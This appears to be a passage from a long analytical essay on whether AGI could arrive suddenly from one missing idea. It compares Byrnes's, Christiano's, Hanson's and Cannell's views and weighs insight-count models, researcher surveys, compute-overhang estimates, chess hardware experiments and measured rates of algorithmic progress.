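Byrnes thinks that imitating human text gives LLMs impressive abilities quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. People learn from each other differently. When we don't understand what someone says, we notice and ask what they mean, and we don't usually start repeating their words in similar situations. Children who grow up without any grammatical language will create one together, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but Byrnes says an LLM that had never seen grammatical language would not start producing it. A commenter disputes this, citing a 2017 experiment in which artificial agents in a shared environment developed symbols with meanings people could interpret.

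A brain-like AGI would also learn new jobs the way people do. Byrnes thinks that developers who wanted an LLM to run a restaurant would collect a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to train in. Human restaurant owners need neither. Similarly, people get much better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to be able to learn any job this way, without a separate research project for each one.

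He thinks such an algorithm would look unimportant for a long time, because it would have to work up to human-level understanding on its own, and it would attract little attention or money until it could do something LLMs couldn't. But any obstacle he can imagine between the algorithm and superintelligence would also stop it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, the hardest problems would already be solved. Developers could add more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in the 100,000 papers he estimates exist on the details of how the brain works.

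Byrnes estimates that the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence will be zero to two years. He expects each training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, because developers would already have made the algorithm faster while it was still obscure. His argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't rely on AI that improves itself. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will have a kind of competence that carries over to everything else, so the important change will already have happened.

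If a new algorithm needed thousands of small improvements before it worked well, his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would be far too low. He looks for evidence of this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train an AI system to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from this period in small models and found that they accounted for a factor of less than 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed another factor of less than 10, so the two groups together explain a factor of less than 100.

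MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, attributes most of the gains to innovations that help more as models get bigger. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Suppose transformers needed a fifth as much compute as LSTMs in small models and a fiftieth as much in large ones. As developers moved from small models to large ones, their algorithms would seem to become ten times more efficient, even if nobody had improved them.

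Byrnes concludes that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer itself and the right settings for it. He takes this as a sign that researchers usually get close to the best version of an idea quickly. In his scenario, they would do the same with the brain's algorithm, so it would become powerful soon after it began to work.

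He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and he says he has no experience training LLMs. His factor of 10 also leaves out better data, methods for handling long texts, and tuning for particular hardware, all of which took a lot of work. He argues that his algorithm would not depend on training data and would need so little compute that researchers could test changes quickly, but it would presumably still need some tuning.

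The transformer partly supports both sides. Its advantage over the LSTM was smaller in small models, so researchers could have underestimated it by testing it only at that scale. But they reached huge models by building larger and larger ones over several years, and each was a weaker version of the next.

### Slightly worse versions

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself. He concludes that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before a real one, and that it will already transform the world. He calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. By everyday standards, this would still be very fast.

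Speed and copying could also make up for a weak algorithm. A program that learned half as well as a person might still do valuable work if it ran fifty times as fast and its owners could make 10,000 copies. Byrnes replies that some obstacle would then have to keep a program that could already do impressive things from reaching superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one that would. But people often fail to foresee obstacles, as rocket engineers' overly optimistic failure estimates show.

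A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that developers could combine the new algorithm with imitation. Human brains don't imitate as much as LLMs do, but a brain-like algorithm would probably perform better if developers modified it and trained it on a vast amount of the best human data. They might also combine it with an LLM. An early version could then be a useful addition to existing products long before it could do anything alone. Byrnes thinks that imitation would only give his algorithm abilities that LLMs already have. That may be true of imitation alone, but a combined system might do some things better than either part.

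Christiano's argument is weakest for inventions that don't work at all below some threshold, such as a nuclear bomb, which needs a critical mass. If learning algorithms are like this, a version that is 90% right might learn nothing. Evidence from LLMs suggests that they aren't. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the individual innovations they tested made only a small difference to efficiency, so a model without one of them would still learn, but somewhat less efficiently. However, they were studying refinements to a kind of system that already worked. An undiscovered algorithm might depend more on getting every part right.

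### Whether people already have the algorithm

Cannell agrees that intelligence is simple but thinks people have already found most of the algorithm. He describes it as an approximate form of Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. In his view, evolution found it several times, AI researchers worked out much of it in the 1990s, and since then they have mainly needed more compute. He thinks OpenAI confirmed this when it scaled up its GPT models to what he calls "proto-AGI". If he is right, ability grows with training compute, and the first AGI will follow a series of weaker systems that use the same algorithm.

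Cannell also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much more efficient than a brain a computer could be. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the physical minimum for the computation it does. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands both the physical limit and the work that connections between neurons do. He thinks the brain is close to the best possible design for conventional computing. If he is right, an AGI would have much less room to improve itself.

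Commenters reply that energy efficiency need not matter much, because a company could build an artificial brain the size of a factory and run it on the output of a power plant. The brain's efficiency also matters more to Yudkowsky's scenario than to Byrnes's, because a jump to AGI requires only an algorithm about as good as the brain's and could happen even if nothing much better is possible.

Cannell's and Byrnes's views are closest on what LLMs lack. Cannell estimates that GPT-4 may have trained on as much text as a person could think through in 1,000 lifetimes. It knew far more than any one person but seemed to lack much of a human expert's fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He suggests that developers could get a different balance of abilities for about the same compute by training a much larger model on much less data. Byrnes would see the same weakness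 as a sign that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm.

Alexander takes a position between them in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists the discoveries that led to modern LLMs, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning models of 2024, and asks how new an approach AGI would need. If the missing idea is about as large as step-by-step reasoning was, developers could add it to existing models, and today's LLMs would be direct ancestors of the first AGI.

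### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Byrnes would be clearly wrong about LLMs if one passed his test of building a billion-dollar company without human help, but nobody has reported this so far. LLMs have continued to improve steadily on broad tests, as gradualists expected, but Byrnes also expected them to get better, cheaper and more widespread. He predicted that they would never carry out projects like founding and running a company, so progress on the abilities he thinks they lack is more informative than progress on broad tests.

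One of these is going beyond what people already know. Developers now train LLMs on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, so the models can learn from their own attempts as well as from human text. By 2025, LLMs could solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have improved a lot at mathematics since. It now looks doubtful that LLMs are limited to existing human knowledge in fields like this. Such a limit remains more plausible for work that a computer can't check, including most of the work of running a company.

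Another is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without forgetting earlier lessons. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that researchers have worked on this for decades but that their models are still toys compared with commercial systems. Some evidence suggests that larger LLMs forget more when they learn something new. Companies work around forgetting by mixing old material in with the new, or by leaving the original model unchanged and adding small trainable layers to it. The slow progress fits Byrnes's view that LLMs lack something important, but companies may also have had little reason to solve the problem while they were still releasing a new model every few months.

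The best evidence for Byrnes's view would be an obscure algorithm that learned without imitation and suddenly overtook LLMs. None has appeared, but in 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he thinks it will attract little attention until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. The lack of a breakthrough so far is therefore almost no evidence against his view.

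Evidence for Christiano's view could arrive earlier. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from systems that fall short of AGI by strict definitions, which fits his view if AGI will develop out of those systems. If Byrnes is right that AGI will use a different algorithm, their commercial success is little evidence of how suddenly AGI will arrive. We would learn more if a brain-like program beat LLMs at one valuable job and then took several years to learn a second, because such a program would be the kind of weaker version that Christiano expects and Byrnes thinks unlikely.

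## Estimates of how many ideas are missing

Byrnes expects a jump partly because he thinks AI lacks one main thing, the brain's learning algorithm. If AGI instead needs twenty separate discoveries, one new design is much less likely to include them all. Suppose a team has to guess every missing idea at once and has an even chance of getting each one right. With one missing idea, its design has a 50% chance of working. With six, the chance is 1 in 64, and with twenty it is about 1 in a million.

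Researchers rarely have to guess everything at once, though. If they can test the twenty ideas one at a time, in systems that already do something useful, the last design will follow nineteen weaker versions and contain only one untested idea, so it may well work on its first full run. The number of missing ideas therefore matters much more for whether somebody could go straight from today's knowledge to AGI than for whether the final design works the first time. Such a jump is most plausible if only a few ideas are missing and they do little until somebody has all of them.

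### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, published a list of the major technical insights behind modern AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. The group counts something as an insight if it makes AI more capable without using more resources, so a bigger computer doesn't qualify. It used the list to build an interactive model that forecasts when people will have found all the insights needed to build AGI.

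Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes the Median Group's model in a review of AI forecasts. In the model, AGI becomes possible once people have found all the necessary insights. The user guesses what fraction of those insights has already been found. To estimate the rate of discovery, the Median Group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, and assumed that new ones would keep arriving at the same rate.

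Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list contains 120 insights and grows by 1.5 a year. If people have found 80% of what AGI needs, the total is 120/0.8 = 150 insights, so 30 are missing. At 1.5 a year, finding them takes 20 years, and AGI arrives in 2046. Other guesses about the fraction give very different dates.

| Fraction already found | Insights still missing | Years to find them | AGI arrives |
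|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 4 | 2030 |
| 90% | 13 | 9 | 2035 |
| 80% | 30 | 20 | 2046 |
| 50% | 120 | 80 | 2106 |
| 10% | 1,080 | 720 | 2746 |

To choose a row, we have to know roughly how many ideas are missing, which is what we wanted to find out. The model converts a guess about missing ideas into a date, but it provides no evidence about whether the guess is right.

The number of missing insights also depends on how finely the list divides them. Splitting every insight into ten smaller ones would give 1,200 insights found at 15 a year, and each row would have ten times as many missing insights but the same date. The dates would not change because the wait in this example is 80 × (1 − f)/f years, where f is the fraction already found and 80 years is the time it takes to find 120 insights at 1.5 a year.

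Users who don't want to pick one fraction can spread their belief over many, for which the model offers a Pareto distribution, a curve that allows for a small chance of extremely large values. In a simple version of this, the chance that AGI needs more than x insights is (120/x)ᵃ, where a is a positive number that the user chooses. The chance of finding them all within t years is then

1 − (80/(80 + t))ᵃ.

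If a is 1, every fraction from 0 to 100% is equally likely. That assumption gives a 23% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2106. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer after 80 years of failure, so setting a to 1 adds very little to a simple count of years.

If a is 1/4, the chance is 6% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 3226. Epoch AI lists similar figures for the Median Group's model, with 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100 and a median date after 3000. The simple version gives such late dates only if we think there is a 50% chance that people have found less than a sixteenth of what AGI needs.

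The chance that just one insight is missing is about 0.8% if a is 1 and 0.2% if a is 1/4. These chances are low largely because the example counts fairly small insights. If we counted only 12 very large ones, and a were 1, the chance that AGI needs no more than 13 would be 1/13, or about 8%. People who say that AGI is "one idea away" presumably have a very large idea in mind.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt that discoveries come at a steady rate. Researchers may have found the easiest insights first, which would make the forecast too optimistic, or growing investment may speed up discovery, which would make it too pessimistic. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% on average and Davidson's 28%.

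### Whether progress comes in large pieces

The economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the value of innovation comes from small advances, and that AI has followed this pattern so far. He accepts that progress is sometimes "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones, as with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

A decade after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky offered the program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy, because it used nothing people had learned about Go and still outperformed earlier programs. Hanson replied that two big gains in a row would impress him more, but that one shouldn't much change our estimate of how large gains usually are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate for earthquakes.

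He also proposed a test using citations. Some fields cite more than others, so the test divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A biology paper with 60 citations, where the average is 20, scores 3, as does a mathematics paper with 15 citations where the average is 5. Hanson cites a review in *Science*, which found that these scores follow the same curve in most fields, with a few papers getting far more citations than the rest, and to about the same degree in each field.

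Hanson reasons that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations would be concentrated in fewer papers than in other fields. He predicted that they wouldn't be, but didn't measure the concentration. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he claims more broadly that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field by this measure. He concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

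Hanson notes that the test could fail if researchers cite papers by rank, so that the best paper in a field gets about the same share of citations whether it is slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better. All fields would then have similar citation curves even if some were much lumpier than others. He thinks this is unlikely and would want clear evidence for it.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with smaller innovations and found that some ideas in AI have mattered much more than others. This suggests that counting all insights equally is a mistake. It doesn't show that progress depends more on a few big ideas in AI than in other fields, which presumably have had ideas as important to them as the transformer was to AI.

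A reader of Hanson's post objected that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them produced a nuclear explosion by itself. So AGI could still arrive in a jump even if every missing idea is small. Citation data can't rule this out, because they measure how much other researchers used each idea.

### Individual guesses

John Carmack, a programmer known for the game *Doom*, founded Keen Technologies to work on AGI. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail* reports that he thought AGI was about half a dozen insights away and saw a 60% chance of "initial success" by 2030. If the six insights are independent and equally hard to find, each must have about a 92% chance of being found by then, since 0.92⁶ is about 0.6. So Carmack must have thought that most of them were easy to find or that finding one would help with the others, unless he meant something less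 than AGI by "initial success".

He was still working on basic problems two years later. In a talk described in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers have become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations. His team had built a robot that plays games on a real Atari console, using a camera to view the screen and physically moving the joystick.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a lower number, saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" to reach AGI (Fortune, 2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He also said that current systems are poor at learning from a few examples, learning continuously, remembering over long periods, and reasoning and planning. Since he listed more than two weaknesses, he seems to expect one breakthrough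 to fix several of them, or ordinary engineering to fix some.

If one discovery gave AI both continual learning and long-term memory, several abilities could improve at once, which matters for a first attempt. But DeepMind would probably add the discovery to its existing models, as Alexander suggests for a missing idea of moderate size, and those models would be weaker versions of the AGI that followed.

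Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks more is missing. He has argued for years that larger LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of how the physical world works. His proposed design has separate modules that perceive the world, predict the results of possible actions and help the system choose between them. If several of these modules need new ideas, a team would have to get each one right and make them work together, so the first complete design would have more ways to fail.

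Other heads of AI companies have spoken as if little or nothing were missing. In early 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI are coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AGI could come as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers saw such claims as marketing, and notes that the claims help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Neither man estimated the number of missing ideas in these remarks. A company that expects to need new ideas can still predict an early date if it thinks its own researchers will find them soon.

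### What surveys of researchers found

AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, draws on a panel of experienced researchers and a survey of 475 people. According to a summary by Teun van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only LLMs.

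That suggests most respondents thought at least one new idea was missing, but someone who expected one and someone who expected fifty could have given the same answer. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and only 19% in companies. Academics may know less about the newest commercial systems, and they have some incentive to think AGI needs more basic research, just as company heads have an incentive to think the opposite.

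According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, and lack a human-like memory for particular events. It also found them weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. Hassabis named several of the same problems. People with different expectations about when AGI will come can therefore largely agree on which abilities are missing, but differ on how hard they will be to add.

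In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers more directly about breakthroughs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the surveys described here, this one comes closest to the question of whether AGI could work on the first attempt, but researchers who expect a breakthrough could still disagree about how many attempts it would take.

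The Cybernews sample is small, and the drop from 76% in the AAAI survey to 52.4% in this one doesn't show that researchers changed their minds, because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and most of them presumably saw no need for another breakthrough.

A much larger survey by AI Impacts asked mainly about dates and risks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The team analysed answers from 1,580 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% of those invited replied. The respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated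 by 2098. Portfolio reports no results about breakthroughs or sudden progress.

AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers might well have given earlier dates. Portfolio also mentions the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

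### What a forecast date leaves out

A forecast date for artificial general intelligence depends on how quickly people find the missing ideas as well as how many there are, so the date alone does not show how many ideas are missing. Suppose one forecaster thinks a single idea is missing and that there is an even chance of finding it within 20 years. Another thinks twenty ideas are missing and that researchers will find about one a year. Both give a median date of 2046.

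The two forecasters disagree about almost everything else. If the yearly chance of finding the single idea is constant, the first forecaster gives a 16% chance of AGI within five years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 40. If the twenty ideas arrive at random and independently of each other, the second forecaster gives a less than one-in-a-million chance of AGI within five years and is almost certain of it within 40. A forecaster who gives the whole range of likely dates therefore tells us more than one who gives only the median.

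The range of dates can mislead too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If one idea were missing and the chance of finding it were the same each year, a 50% chance by 2047 would imply an 11% chance by 2027. But a survey can also produce a wide range of dates by combining the answers of people who expect AGI soon with those of people who expect it much later, so the close match doesn't mean that researchers thought one idea was missing.

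Forecast dates also change for reasons unrelated to missing ideas. The median fell from 2059 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the rounds are very similar, but that in 2023 the team began inviting people from six publication venues instead of two, so some of the change may come from asking different people. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, mostly because the model better accounted for how AI speeds up AI research.

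A very late forecast date is somewhat more informative. Epoch AI found that models based on broad historical patterns put much more probability on dates centuries away than models based on trends in computing did. It thinks these late dates most likely represent futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. People who forecast by judgement usually gave earlier dates than either kind of model, and Epoch AI suspects most of them were relying on recent progress in machine learning.

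Even if we knew how many ideas are missing, we wouldn't know how many attempts would be needed. Researchers might find one idea after 10,000 failed experiments, or find six and combine them correctly the first time. A forecast date also includes any delay after a design works. In the AI Impacts survey, machines must be both better and cheaper than people, so if a laboratory built a capable system in 2036 but couldn't make it cheaper than people until 2042, the answer would be 2042, regardless of the number of attempts.

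## Whether spare computing power would let one new idea suffice

A team that found the last missing idea would still need a machine powerful enough to run it. If such machines were already plentiful, the team could go straight from the idea to an AGI, even if its first version wasted most of its computing power. A situation in which far more compute is available than a newly found algorithm needs is called a compute overhang.

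### Two meanings of overhang

*Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining the term every time or avoiding it, because people use it in so many ways. The most common definition among the author's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author objects that this claim is almost uninformative, because very little hardware would be enough with perfect methods. A commenter replies that the claim becomes useful if we count only algorithms that researchers could realistically find. The size of an overhang then depends on which ideas are within reach as well as on how much hardware exists.

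In the sense most relevant here, a hardware overhang means that enough compute is available for AGI but nobody knows the right algorithm. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, once someone finds the algorithm, there will probably be many powerful AI systems as soon as there is one. If someone instead finds the algorithm before the hardware is cheap, the first system will be very expensive and such systems will stay rare for a while.

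In discussions of AI policy, an overhang usually means compute that builds up while something stops developers from using it. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years but chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger systems. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress would follow only if the restriction ended suddenly and developers could largely catch up to where they would have been without it. They might instead continue from where they stopped, at the old rate.

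There is little historical evidence of catching up. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports finding no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend line.

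An overhang from a pause needs no new idea, so it is mostly separate from the question of whether one idea could produce AGI. The same search found a more relevant case. Optical cables stopped improving for a time because the next generation needed three changes that only worked together. Progress was fast once engineers had all three, but it only returned the cables to their earlier trend, which AI Impacts doesn't count as a jump.

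### From one training run to thousands of copies

AI Impacts describes a common argument for expecting a jump. If searching for a design takes much more compute than training it, and training takes much more than running the trained system, then anyone with enough compute for the search has enough to run a huge number of copies.

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The computers then perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If one copy of the finished system needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same computers can run over 11,000 copies as soon as training ends.

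Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a higher figure for LLMs. It estimates that the compute used to train a leading system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. But the first AI able to do expert research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

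The copies would make a successful AGI much more powerful, but they can be made only once its design works, so they can't help the first attempt succeed. AI Impacts replies to the argument that nearly every product takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop, and that software is especially easy to copy. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of computers can run it the same week, but most of them already had a slightly worse player, so quality doesn't jump. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying may amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it doesn't see how copying could start one.

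*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, treats overhang the same way. If AI approaches human level slowly, developers learn to use more of the available compute, and the surplus gradually disappears. If a breakthrough takes AI far above the trend, the new system can use the whole surplus at once, which makes the jump much larger.

Suppose the best existing software can do 90% of an office's work, and 11,000 copies of it are already running. Replacing them with 11,000 AGIs adds the last 10%. If the software can do only 5% of the work, the same replacement adds the other 95%. The number of copies is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how good the earlier software was.

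If hardware is the last requirement to be met, there is no overhang, but a jump in capability is still possible. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the deliberately cartoonish example of a language model that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on some test when its developers give it more compute. The gain is on trend, but the smaller model can write news articles and plan only a day ahead, while the larger one can run a company and plan a year ahead.

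### What happened when reasoning models met spare compute

The AI industry had a small overhang in 2024. Until then, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), researchers then found ways to make much better use of post-training, which led to models that reason step by step. The new methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $202 million to train now cost $22 million.

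Post-training had used so little compute that developers could increase the amount very quickly. One estimate was tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of the pre-training level to 100% in eight months. Developers still couldn't use the whole surplus at once, because they had to test the methods extensively, especially on large models, and collect suitable training problems. OpenAI made GPT-5 by applying these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

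*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Of the notable models the paper lists, the best in June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released that September, reached 2.16. That gain of 0.35 units took about three months, when it would normally have taken between seven and eight. By this rough measure, the new idea put AI about five months ahead of the trend.

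That jump is tiny compared with the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate one. This is only one case, and the idea improved systems that already worked well. But it shows developers using up a surplus over several models, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* says they can.

### How much compute a brain's work needs

Whether there is an overhang for AGI depends on how much compute AGI would take. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so most estimates start there. Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy.

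One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the number of signals that cross the connections between the brain's neurons each second, which is somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what each signal does, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary at under 10%. Byrnes's figure is lower, at around 10¹⁴, which is roughly what one high-end gaming chip can do.

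These estimates are for running a brain-like system. For training, we can ask how much computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ operations in that time. The table compares several estimates with the 10²⁶ FLOP training run from the earlier example.

| Operations per second for one brain | Copies the training computers could run | Compute for 30 years of learning | 30-year lives in one 10²⁶ FLOP run |
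|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 116,000 | 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 11,600 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 116 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²¹ | None | 10³⁰ FLOP | 1/10,000 |

If the 10¹⁵ estimate is right, a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP could make 100 full attempts at a design that learned as efficiently as a person, or one attempt at a design that was 100 times less efficient. The second option is the main way an overhang could help a first full run succeed. Engineers' first version of an idea is usually clumsy, but with enough spare compute it might still work.

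But nobody knows how inefficient the first version would be. A newborn's brain comes with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to develop, and a 100-fold surplus of computing power may not make up for lacking it. Today's LLMs learn from far more text than anyone could read. A first AGI that learned as inefficiently as they do could use up the whole surplus.

A small company could afford the compute for one life at Carlsmith's central figure. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 chips can do 10²⁴ operations in about a month, which costs around $2 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. The cost would be around $200,000 at Byrnes's figure and $200 million at 10¹⁷ operations per second.

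The world has plenty of chips for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that computing power, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total. If one H100 could do the work of one brain, the chips those five developers weren't using could run more than eight million AGIs.

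Very little of this compute is idle, however. Companies use it to recommend videos, generate images, study biology and run smaller language models, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A team with a new idea could easily outbid other customers for 1,000 chips, but not for eight million. The share outside the leading companies may also shrink. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest developers' combined share of the world's AI compute grows from 20% to about 80% within five years.

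So there is probably enough computing power for an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person. That makes a sudden success possible on existing machines, but it is not evidence about whether anyone will find such an algorithm.

### Old chess computers and new programs

Chess lets us measure an overhang after the fact. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov using 480 chips built specially for chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment to find out how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with a better program. The experimenter had a modern program, Stockfish 8, play against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions, and matched each copy's speed to an old machine.

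The answer was an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same experimenter's follow-up a year later, used speeds measured on real old computers and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the chess programs of their own time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. So for about ten years, people owned machines that could have played like a world champion if somebody had written the right program. The compute overhang was a factor of 100 to 1,000.

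Nobody used the spare computing power to make a large jump in chess. Chess programs improved in many steps, and AI Impacts found no jump in their ratings equal to even ten years of progress. This is good evidence that a large amount of spare computing power can exist for a long time and disappear gradually, at least when there are many small improvements to find.

The experiment tested whether old computers could run Stockfish, not whether people could have developed it on them. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of fast games. A good 2021 processor examines about 560 times as many positions per second as one from 1999, so a test that takes an hour on the new one would take more than three weeks on the old one. Programmers in the 1990s had enough compute to run Stockfish, but perhaps not enough to develop it. The same could be true of AGI, though Byrnes expects training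 to take little enough compute that researchers can test many versions.

The overhang also shrank on very slow machines. Halving the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move lowered its rating by only 14 points when it started with about 17 million, but by 335 points when it started with about 8,500. A better algorithm still needs some minimum amount of compute before it performs better.

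*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about eight times faster in those years, so better hardware alone would not have closed the gap. The test covered only fast games.

Other problems have had larger overhangs. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But production planning, like chess, was a well-defined problem that programs could already solve, and nobody has shown that general intelligence is similar.

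### How fast AI algorithms are improving

Whenever somebody finds a more efficient algorithm, existing computers can do more than people thought. If efficiency triples in a year, last year's machines had a threefold overhang. Past rates of progress therefore give some idea of how large an overhang a few years of research could reveal.

The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). More recent estimates disagree widely. Ho and colleagues got values between 2 and 400 times a year from the tests they combined, with a median of about 10, and they call these estimates quite unreliable. In another analysis from December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got 16 to 60 times a year since 2023.

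| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Forethought | Training and running LLMs, a judgment from several studies | About 4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Recent models, compared by test results | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 |
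| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figures cover mostly pre-training, while Scher's also includes post-training, which has improved a great deal. He also measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an ability that an earlier model already has. Matching an ability is probably easier than reaching it first, because developers know that it is possible and can train on the earlier model's output.

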